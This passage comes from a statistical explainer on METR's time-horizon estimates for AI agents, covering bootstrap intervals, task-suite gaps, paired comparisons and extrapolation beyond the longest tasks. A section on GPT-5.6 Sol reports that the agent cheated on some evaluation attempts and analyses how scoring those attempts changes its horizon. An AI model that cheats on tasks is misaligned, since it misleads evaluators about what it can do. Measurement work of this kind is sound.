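METR has never fully specified that population of tasks. When it released TH1.1, it wrote that it had updated the suite without rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Since TH1.1 kept most of the original tasks, the new horizons should have stayed well inside the old intervals. Most did, but the horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

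The interval is also unsuitable for comparing two sets of attempts on the same tasks because, as METR notes, it overstates how much a horizon would change if METR only reran the agent on those tasks.

Several other errors are missing from the interval, because every replicate contains them in the same form:

- Human times. A task keeps its human time however often METR redraws it. Random errors in these times do add something to the interval's width, since a task that drops out takes its error with it. But errors can also push all the horizons in one direction, and redrawing cannot reveal this. METR's March 2026 post names noise in the human times as an important source of uncertainty that its method leaves out.
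- The choice of curve. METR fits a logistic curve to all 10,000 replicates. If success rates really follow some other shape, all 10,000 fits are wrong in a similar way.
- Scoring decisions. Kwa and colleagues tried using the agents' continuous scores instead of passes and fails, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon came out at nearly two hours. The published interval on the original suite ran from 28 to 94 minutes. They think the continuous version overstates the horizon, because averaging half marks is easier on most tasks than matching a person half the time.
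- How METR runs the agent. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time each on getting good performance from o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the others. More work on an agent could raise its horizon.
- Work unlike the suite. No amount of redrawing software tasks produces a legal case or a negotiation. Even within technical work the range is limited. On METR's 16-point scale of messiness, the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks average 3.2 and none scores above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15.

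METR still considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and the interval does include that, as far as similar tasks go.

### Is the interval too wide or too narrow?

Redrawing at several levels is common for grouped data. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), for example, redraws whole simulation runs and then the agents within each run, to avoid treating agents from the same run as independent. But this method counts some of the noise twice. A family's results already reflect chance in which tasks METR wrote for it and how the attempts turned out. Redrawing whole families therefore captures the variation from families, tasks and attempts, and redrawing tasks and attempts as well adds the variation from those two again.

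In the GPT-5 example, which has three tasks per family and six attempts per task, the three-level bootstrap overestimates the variance by 22 percent on average, making the interval about 10 percent too wide. If every family had only one task, the excess would be about 3 percent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* avoids this by resampling only families, with 1,000 replicates per interval.

A small number of families, by contrast, makes the interval too narrow. The spread among a few families tends to be smaller than the spread in the population they come from, and the percentile method doesn't account for the uncertainty in that spread. For a simple average of normally distributed family results, the interval is about 2 percent too narrow with 79 families, 18 percent with 10, and 37 percent with 5.

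For most agents, 79 families are plenty. Far fewer matter for the weakest and strongest agents, because only some families contain tasks near their horizons. GPT-2, the clearest case, could not run in METR's software for the longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on all of them. All its successes come from the five SWAA families, and its interval is probably much too narrow. The strongest agents have a similar problem with long tasks, as only 31 tasks in TH1.1 take people eight hours or more.

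Unequal family sizes make this somewhat worse, because a replicate that contains a large family three times can differ greatly from one that omits it, although the family weights limit this effect.

Taking percentiles directly gives the same interval whether METR works in minutes or in logarithms, but it handles lopsided results less well. In TH1.1, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper side is longer than the lower one even on a logarithmic scale, because some replicates overshoot the original estimate by a large factor. If redrawn suites tend to overshoot the original estimate, the original suite may have overshot the true horizon too, in which case the interval should extend further down and less far up. The basic bootstrap, another standard method, makes this adjustment by reflecting the replicates around the estimate. On a logarithmic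 scale, it would turn the same percentiles into an interval from 140 to 602 minutes.

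## How wide are the intervals, and can two agents still be told apart?

A typical 95% interval for a 50% horizon runs from about half the estimate to about twice it. The table gives the values METR published when it released TH1.1 in January 2026, next to its results on the original suite. Horizons are in minutes, and each ratio is the upper end of the interval divided by the lower end.

| Agent | TH1 horizon (interval) | Ratio | TH1.1 horizon (interval) | Ratio |
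| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 4.1 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 4.0 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 3.4 | 60 (32–106) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 3.4 | 121 (74–201) | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | 3.5 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 3.3 | 101 (58–170) | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | 4.9 | – | – |
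| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | 3.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 4.1 | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | 4.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | 5.1 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170–729) | 4.3 |

All these figures predate the correction of 3 March 2026. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the intervals.

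On TH1.1, the horizons of the leading agents released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months. A fourfold interval covers two doublings, so at one doubling every four months it is equivalent to eight months of progress. GPT-5's interval, for example, runs from about three and a half months behind its estimate to almost five months ahead. The TH1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covers three and a half doublings, or 14 months.

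The ends of a 95% interval are fairly extreme values. If the bootstrapped horizons follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and their 95% interval is fourfold, about two-thirds of them lie within a twofold range. Even so, Thomas Kwa writes in his January note for METR that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new agent is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

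### What the larger suite changed

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed the most. METR first published it as 109 to 1,225 minutes. The January release gives 110 to 1,268 minutes for the same suite in one table and 104 to 1,285 in another, presumably because each calculation used new random draws. On TH1.1, the interval is 170 to 729 minutes. Its upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, and its lower end rose from 38 to 53 percent of the estimate.

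METR attributes the narrower interval to the additional tasks, especially the long ones. TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 31 in TH1.1. With so few, a bootstrap replicate could easily omit most of the long tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed, which could make the fitted horizon much higher.

The intervals for the other agents narrowed less or not at all. On a logarithmic scale, o3's interval became about 19 percent narrower and Claude Opus 4's about 9 percent narrower. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, and those for both versions of GPT-4 became slightly wider. GPT-4's intervals probably widened because its horizon fell to about three and a half minutes, close to the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, where there are few tasks to estimate it from.

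Adding tasks narrows the intervals slowly. Turning a fourfold interval into a twofold one would take four times as many task families, about 316 instead of 79.

### Only 14 tasks between one and four hours

For most of 2025, the best agents had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, the critical blog post from December 2025, points out that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. It argues that an agent could therefore gain a lot by solving one or two more of them, and that people were basing forecasts and investment decisions on very little data.

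To see how much one task matters, suppose a suite has 100 unrelated tasks, spread evenly over ten doublings from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes, and an agent passes 60 of them. If every task has the same weight, the best-fitting logistic curve predicts as many passes in total as the agent achieved, which is 60. The curve is also symmetrical, so if it levels off before the ends of the suite, the failures it predicts below the horizon balance the passes it predicts above. The horizon must then be six doublings above one minute, or 64 minutes, almost regardless of which 60 tasks the agent passed. One more pass would add a tenth of a doubling and raise the horizon to 69 minutes.

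Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling. At that density, passing one more task lengthens the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10 percent, and passing two more lengthens it by 22 percent. These changes are large when comparing two new agents, but well within the published intervals.

The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose failures on all six tasks of two to four hours pulled its horizon down to 59 minutes. On the other eight of the 14 tasks, which take one to two hours, it passed about 60 percent of its attempts. A curve with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 fits the two groups badly but gets their total right:

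| Human time | Tasks | Passes predicted by the curve | Actual passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 hours | 8 | 3.3 | about 4.8 |
| 2–4 hours | 6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Together | 14 | 4.9 | about 4.8 |

The eight tasks of one to two hours are weak evidence for a higher horizon, though on their own they would suggest one of perhaps two hours. If all attempts at a task have the same result, a success rate of 60 percent on eight tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) of about 17 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true rate could well be 40 percent.

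The post's other complaint is that the published description of HCAST lists the topic of every task. Many of the tasks in the critical range are cybersecurity contests or involve training machine-learning systems, and AI companies already train their agents on such work. A company could raise its horizon by collecting more training material of this kind, even unintentionally. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because redrawing the tasks never changes their topics. METR did check a narrower concern by leaving out the tasks with public instructions and solutions, which make up about 15 percent of TH1.1. This generally changes 50% horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but it lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, by 40 percent.

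### Does the result depend on the logistic curve?

The blog post also suggests that the steady exponential trend in horizons may come from the logistic curve itself. Its author assumed a slope of 0.7 for every agent, calculated horizons from each agent's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks it had passed, and got about the same trend. This works because the overall success rate almost determines the horizon when tasks are spread evenly, as in the imaginary suite of 100 tasks. But this also weakens the objection, because any symmetrical curve would give nearly the same horizon from the same success rate. The agents' success rates still have to rise at a steady pace for the horizons to grow exponentially.

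In the discussion below the post, a METR employee replaced the logistic curves with straight lines and still found an exponential trend. Straight lines are similar to logistic curves in the middle, so this is a fairly weak test.

Another commenter had already tried a more demanding method, which produces a 95% confidence set for an agent's horizon without assuming any particular shape for the whole curve. For each task length on a fine grid (1 minute, 2 minutes, 3 minutes and so on), the commenter estimated the agent's success rate by local linear regression, which fits a straight line to the results for tasks close to that length. The confidence set contains every length at which the data could not rule out a 50% success rate. The method gives no single best estimate, so the commenter plotted the median of each set. The sets were somewhat wider than METR's intervals, and the overall trend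 was similar.

They were wider because local regression can't use distant tasks. With the logistic curve, a pass on a 10-minute task and a failure on a 16-hour task both help to locate a two-hour horizon, since the curve connects success rates at all lengths. The imaginary suite shows how much this helps. Let $\rho$ be the number of tasks per natural-log unit of human time. Each additional pass raises $\log h$ by $1/\rho$. If each task is either always passed or always failed, the total number of passes has a variance of $\rho/\beta$, so

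$$\text{standard error of } \log h = \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\beta}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho\,\beta}}$$

Seven tasks per doubling gives $\rho = 7/0.693 = 10.1$. The average slope on the original suite was about 0.87, so the standard error is about 0.34. The 95% interval extends $1.96 \times 0.34$ in each direction on the log scale, which is a factor of about 1.9 and close to the width of METR's actual intervals. The table shows the effect of keeping the same curve but using only tasks within a certain distance of the horizon.

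| Tasks used | Number of tasks | 95% interval extends by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one doubling of the horizon | 14 | 3.4 in each direction |
| Within two doublings | 28 | 2.5 |
| Within three doublings | 42 | 2.2 |
| All | the whole suite | 1.9 |

An estimate based only on the 14 tasks between one and four hours would have a much wider interval than METR's, with an upper end about 11 times the lower end. Most of METR's extra precision comes from tasks within three doublings of the horizon (15 minutes to 16 hours for a two-hour horizon). Tasks further away add little, because the agent almost always passes the short ones and fails the long ones.

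This precision depends on the curve having roughly the right shape. If it doesn't, tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon can shift the estimate in the wrong direction without widening the interval.

### Overlapping intervals do not make two agents equal

In April 2026, another blog post complained that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable, and concluded that the measure cannot distinguish them. A METR employee replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so the differences between agents are generally significant.

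The reply depends on all the agents facing the same tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for agents as an average task 4.7 times as long. If METR happens to choose two-hour tasks that are easy for their length, the horizons of all agents near two hours come out too long, and if it chooses hard ones, too short. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the errors as highly correlated between agents. The two horizons can both be wrong by a factor of two while the ratio between them is about right.

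Suppose the errors in two agents' log horizons each have a standard error of 0.4, which gives a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.2 times the estimate. If the correlation between the errors is $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 - 2r \times 0.4 \times 0.4}$$

The standard error of the difference is 0.57 if the two agents' errors are uncorrelated, but falls to 0.25 if their correlation is 0.8, because most of the error is then common to both agents and cancels. A difference in log horizons is the logarithm of a ratio, so these standard errors determine how many times longer one horizon must be before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The last column converts that ratio into months, assuming horizons double every four months.

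| Test | Smallest ratio of horizons that passes | Equivalent progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two 95% intervals do not overlap | 4.8 | 9 months |
| Difference significant, errors unrelated | 3.0 | 6 months |
| Difference significant, correlation 0.38 | 2.4 | 5 months |
| Difference significant, correlation 0.8 | 1.6 | 3 months |

Requiring that two agents' intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether their horizons differ, even when the errors are unrelated. It allows for the lower horizon being at the top of its interval while the higher one is at the bottom, but both errors are unlikely to be that large in opposite directions.

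METR has not published the correlation between the errors in two agents' horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that agents' success rates on individual tasks have an average correlation of 0.71. Much of that correlation arises because every agent does well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Kwa and colleagues also calculated how far each agent's success rate on a task was above or below the curve's prediction, as a share of the prediction. The average correlation between agents on this measure was 0.38. That average includes pairs of very different agents, and the correlation is probably higher for two agents with similar horizons.

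Kwa's January note for METR describes the error bars for comparisons between agents as "a bit smaller". When two horizons are equally uncertain, the difference between them has a smaller standard error than either horizon only if the correlation is above 0.5. If Kwa means smaller than the error bars on a single horizon, the correlation is somewhat above 0.5, and 0.8 may be optimistic.

The correlation between two agents' errors affects whether they can be told apart. On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is 1.8 times as long as o3's, and their intervals overlap between 117 and 201 minutes. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.36 and 0.25 in natural-log units. If the errors were uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.7 to 4.2, so o3 could have the longer horizon. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from 1.2 to 2.7, and GPT-5 would be clearly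 ahead.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are harder to tell apart. The ratio is 1.5, and even a correlation of 0.8 gives an interval from 0.95 to 2.4, which includes 1. METR's data therefore favor Claude Opus 4.5 but don't quite establish that its time horizon is longer. The employee's reply is right for agents released a year apart, but not necessarily for agents next to each other on METR's chart.

### A bootstrap for comparing agents

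A paired bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the ratio directly, without anyone having to guess the correlation. It changes METR's procedure in one important way, by using the same tasks for both agents in each replicate:

1. Draw families, and tasks within them, once for both agents.
2. Redraw each agent's attempts at those tasks separately, since luck on individual attempts is not shared.
3. Fit a curve to each agent's results and record the ratio of the two horizons.
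4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratios.

If the resulting interval does not include 1, the agents' horizons differ by more than the choice of tasks can easily explain.

The suite of three families from the bootstrap example shows why the shared draw matters. Agent A is the agent from that example, with a horizon of 79 minutes. Agent B is weaker. It passes three of four attempts at the 30-minute crossword and two of four at the two-hour one. On data cleaning, it passes all four attempts at the 15-minute task and one of four at the one-hour task. On the hidden functions, it passes one of four at the one-hour task and none at the four-hour task. These are the horizons after redrawing only the families:

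| Families drawn | Agent A | Agent B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each family once | 79 min | 52 min | 1.5 |
| Crosswords twice, data cleaning once | 190 min | 80 min | 2.4 |
| Crosswords once, hidden functions twice | 64 min | 46 min | 1.4 |

Both agents do better when crosswords come up twice and worse when the hidden functions come up twice. Agent A has the longer horizon in all three draws. Drawing tasks separately for each agent could pair agent A's worst result in the table with agent B's best, giving a ratio of 0.8, or agent A's best with agent B's worst, giving 4.1. Agent B would then sometimes appear to be ahead, although it never outperforms agent A on any task in the suite.

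METR bootstraps each agent separately, so its published intervals don't capture this link between two agents. The tables in the TH1.1 release give an interval for each horizon but not for the ratio of two horizons. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can compute a paired interval for the ratio.

METR used a paired test when it compared Vivaria, its old software for running agents, with its replacement, Inspect. It ran five agents on the original tasks under both and compared each agent's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. Their confidence intervals would not have shown this. For example, o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes under Inspect (interval 39 to 150). Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more, from 122 to 164 minutes, but the test found no significant difference in its scores. A paired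 test can detect a small difference that is consistent across tasks, but it may not detect a larger change in the horizon that comes from a few tasks.

### Why the trend is more certain than a single horizon

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The uncertainty is about 19 percent in each direction, compared with a factor of two for a typical horizon.

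Part of the reason is again that the agents share errors. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line moves up by one doubling, but its slope stays the same. Errors that are not shared partly cancel when the line is fitted to a dozen agents.

The long period also makes the trend less sensitive to errors in individual horizons. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is almost 12 doublings. Even if the line depended only on these two agents, a factor-of-two error in one horizon would change the estimated number of doublings by only about 9 percent. This is why Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the horizon of any particular agent.

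An error in the trend's slope also affects forecasts much more than an error in the horizons themselves. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving o1's horizon delays the predicted arrival of agents with a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

The trend is less certain over shorter periods. Changing the tasks affects agents differently, because GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take a few hours. With TH1.1, GPT-4's horizons fell and GPT-5's rose, which made the trend steeper. For agents released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161). METR notes that the new value is within the old interval, but this is not very reassuring, because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the two suites probably measure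 slightly different trends.

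## What happens when an agent solves most of the longest tasks?

To locate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. The strongest agents of 2026 pass so many of the longest tasks in TH1.1 that few failures remain for estimating where the curve falls. Passes on long tasks still rule out a short horizon, so the lower end of the confidence interval stays informative, but the upper end can reach days or weeks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that if an agent solved all the hardest tasks, the results would set no upper limit on its horizon.

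### How the upper end runs away

A hypothetical suite has 20 tasks that take a person one hour and 5 that take 16 hours. Each task is its own family, and the agent always gets the same result when it repeats a task. It passes 19 of the one-hour tasks and 3 of the 16-hour tasks.

With only two task lengths, the best-fitting curve goes exactly through both success rates, 95 percent at one hour and 60 percent at 16 hours. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.41 over these four doublings, or 0.63 per doubling. At that rate they reach zero 4.6 doublings from one hour, so the 50% horizon is 25 hours. The suite has no task of that length, so the estimate comes from extending the curve past the data.

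A full bootstrap would redraw all 25 tasks, but redrawing only the five long ones is enough to show the problem. The last column of the table includes five additional tasks of 256 hours each (more than six working weeks), and the agent fails all of them.

| 16-hour tasks passed in the replicate | Share of replicates | 50% horizon | 50% horizon with the 256-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 9% | 6.6 h or less | 6.5 h or less |
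| 2 | 23% | 11.4 h | 10.5 h |
| 3 | 35% | 25 h | 17 h |
| 4 | 26% | 189 h | 27 h |
| 5 | 8% | none | 43 h |

When a replicate replaces one failed long task with a passed one, the horizon rises from 25 hours to 189. In 8% of replicates, both failed long tasks drop out. The agent then does better on 16-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, so the fitted curve rises with task length and never falls to 50%. A 95% interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of replicates, so these replicates leave it with no upper end. Its lower end is 6.6 hours.

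A weaker agent doesn't have this problem on the same suite. If it passes only one of the five long tasks, its horizon is 6.6 hours and the upper end of its interval is 25 hours, less than four times the estimate. Adding longer tasks also solves the problem for the stronger agent. When its five failures on 256-hour tasks are included, its interval runs from 6.5 to 43 hours.

Rearranging the odds equation shows how much depends on the success rate at the end of the suite. If an agent passes a share $p$ of tasks with human time $t$, and its curve goes through that point with slope $\beta$, its horizon is

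$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If tasks take 16 hours and the slope is 0.6, about what METR finds for recent agents, a success rate of 50 percent gives a horizon of 16 hours, 60 percent gives 31 hours, 70 percent gives 66 hours and 80 percent gives 161 hours. With five tasks, one extra pass raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. The shallow slope increases the effect of that pass on the horizon, since at a slope of 1 a success rate of 80 percent would give a horizon of only 64 hours.

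### Five tasks of 16 hours or longer

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 5 of them take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. Most of the information about a horizon comes from tasks within three doublings of it, as we saw with the imaginary suite of evenly spread tasks. For a 16-hour horizon, those are tasks of 2 to 128 hours. The original suite had about seven tasks per doubling between one and four hours. Matching that density from 16 to 128 hours would take about 21 tasks, the longest lasting about three working weeks.

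The human times for the longest tasks are also less certain. When METR (2026) released TH1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other 26 depend on estimates. An agent may pass a "20-hour" task because the task would really take a human 10 hours. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14 percent.

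### Claude Opus 4.6

TH1.1 cut the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from a ratio of 11.5 to one of 4.3. About three weeks later, on 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's next agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an interval from 6 to 98 hours, a ratio of about 16. On 3 March METR corrected the penalty, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee gives the new interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

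The upper end of the interval is 13 times the lower end. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. The interval is lopsided, with an upper end 5.5 times the estimate and a lower end a little over 40 percent of it.

The uncertainty looks smaller when expressed as success rates. METR estimates the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. If the slope stays the same, a 5-hour horizon means passing 33% of 16-hour tasks, and a 66-hour horizon means passing 70%. On five such tasks, that is one or two passes versus three or four. A handful of tasks can't distinguish these success rates well, and because the curve is shallow, the gap between them corresponds to a 13-fold range of horizons.

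The fitted curve also extends well beyond the tasks in the suite. It predicts a 37 percent success rate on 30-hour tasks, and everything below that rate is extrapolation. METR says in its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions that the data don't meaningfully constrain the curve's right-hand tail.

The same post shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimated horizon. Removing the 34 tasks that METR has made public (1 SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks) lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, and RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 already passed every attempt at one of the five RE-Bench tasks. The table compares the two agents on the other four.

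| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a small language model to chat, using reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with a damaged embedding layer | 50% | 100% |

Every RE-Bench task has a human time of eight hours. At that length, the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 56 percent, so near-perfect results on these tasks push the whole curve to the right. Among the public HCAST tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not mastered, Opus 4.6 improved on only one, a symbolic-regression task where the success rate rose from 0 to 83 percent.

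METR attributes the high RE-Bench scores to Claude Opus 4.6's skill at optimisation. The goal of a RE-Bench task is to get the best possible score on some measure, and the agent is particularly good at this, including on other tasks that Anthropic used to test it. Training on the published solutions could also have raised the scores, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the agent had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR therefore treats the high scores as genuine and the 40 percent drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

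The private-task result is well inside the published interval, but it also suggests that the interval may be too narrow. The names of the five RE-Bench tasks suggest that METR counts each one as a separate family. If so, the bootstrap treats them as unrelated, and only about one replicate in 175 leaves out all five. But an agent that is good at optimisation will tend to do well on all of them. If RE-Bench were resampled as a single unit, more than a third of the replicates would leave it out.

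Several other changes to the analysis also mostly lower the estimate, including ignoring failures on very easy tasks, capping the longest human times and using other curves. METR notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive agent to these choices because it was closest to the limit of what the task suite can measure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its results page on 8 May. It gave the 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, METR warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Nguyen and Fithian note that the original plot ended with this agent.

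This interval is narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the horizon is longer. One possible reason is that the fitted curve is steeper. A steeper curve would not make the extrapolation more reliable, because every replicate still depends on the curve being logistic at lengths where METR has no tasks.

The lower end is therefore more useful, because it is based on tasks in the suite. It indicates that Claude Mythos Preview can probably do about half of the tasks that take a person a full working day. METR's data don't establish that Mythos Preview has a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4.6. If "at least 16 hours" is treated as exactly 16, its horizon is 1.3 times as long. Even if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, a rough 95% interval for that ratio would run from 0.6 to 2.9.

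The result alarmed some people online, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the agent had "broken" the graph. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring. He accepted that Claude Mythos Preview basically solves all of METR's tasks at the 50 percent level, but pointed out that the suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at 80 or 95 percent success.

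Marcus is right that the 80% horizon is easier to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 70 minutes, and many tasks are shorter than that and many are longer. But the long tasks still affect it. In the invented suite, going from three passes to four on the 16-hour tasks raises the 80% horizon about threefold, from 5.5 to 16 hours, while the 50% horizon rises more than sevenfold.

A 16-hour horizon means that the curve predicts failure on half of the 16-hour tasks, so it is also too strong to say that the agent solves all the tasks at the 50 percent level. The agent still fails some of METR's tasks, but too few of METR's tasks are long enough to show at what length its success rate drops below half and keeps falling.

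### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR could not settle on one 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 it reported 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the agent had cheated. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a wider range than the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. A horizon that doubles every four months would take about a year and a half to grow from 11.3 to 270 hours.

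Counting a cheated attempt as a failure gives the shortest horizon, counting it as a pass gives the longest, and leaving it out gives one in between. The difference can be large even if cheating is rare.

Suppose the agent in the invented suite honestly passes three of the five 16-hour tasks, fails one and cheats on the last:

| Scoring of the cheated task | 16-hour tasks passed | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
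| Failure | 3 of 5 | 25 h |
| Left out | 3 of 4 | 83 h |
| Pass | 4 of 5 | 189 h |

One task out of 25 can change the horizon by a factor of more than seven. If the agent had cheated on a one-hour task instead, the effect would be much smaller, because there are 20 of those and the horizon is far from one hour.

The bootstrap can't account for this choice, because METR scores the attempts before resampling them. If a cheated attempt is scored as a failure, it is a failure in every replicate that includes it. Running more replicates makes the interval under that scoring rule more precise but gives no information about the other two rules. METR could publish an interval for each of the three rules, but combining them into one would require deciding how likely each rule is to be right. More attempts or tasks can't settle that, because the rules measure different things.

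Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent actually did the work. This is closest to what a user would care about, and it fits METR's usual practice of reviewing suspicious attempts and changing their scores. But it may understate the agent's ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly.

Leaving out the cheated attempts avoids guessing what would have happened without cheating, but it assumes that the agent would have done about as well on them as on other attempts at tasks of the same length. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, the remaining attempts are too easy and the estimated horizon is too long. Counting cheating as a pass measures the ability to get a passing score by any means. That could interest someone studying how agents get around restrictions, but it is a poor measure of how long a piece of work the agent can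 complete.

The 11.3-hour figure is therefore the most natural one to compare with earlier horizons, as a cautious estimate of what the agent can do. However, METR did not consider any of its values for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Its policy is to publish a horizon on its results page once it has an estimate it is confident in, and in early September 2026 the page still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Adding longer tasks

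Better statistics can't make up for the lack of failures on long tasks. METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that it would have to build much longer tasks, because most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds such tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

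In principle, such tasks bring down an upper end that is far too high, as the 256-hour failures did in the invented suite, but only as long as agents fail them. If horizons keep doubling every four months, maintaining seven tasks per doubling means adding seven tasks every four months, with the tasks in each set twice as long as those in the previous one.

Measuring human times for such tasks is also very expensive. At the usual four attempts per task, timing people on one 256-hour task would take roughly 1,000 hours of paid work, about 40 percent of the total for the original suite. Estimating the times is much cheaper, but errors in the estimates can shift the right side of the curve, where the new tasks matter most.

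The update's more open-ended tasks raise a different measurement problem. In one task, agents designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful, although newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, agents scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

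A program can't easily check work like this, so whether it passes depends on the judges. Under a stricter standard, work rated "borderline above the bar" would fail. On a few very long tasks, the choice of standard could move a horizon as much as the scoring of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

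OpenAI reported in the same week that its systems do worse on real work assigned by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that gap, but it suggests that a suite with more open-ended work would give shorter horizons than one with only program-scored tasks, even if the human times were the same. If METR adds tasks that are both longer and harder to verify, either difference could explain a lower success rate on them. To separate the two effects, METR would need long tasks that a program can score and short tasks that require a human judge.

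## Why do failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve?

The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is shallow. Its slope is about 0.6, so its 80% horizon (70 minutes) is about a tenth of its 50% horizon (12 hours). Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for the agents from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those slopes would have been slightly steeper without METR's penalty.

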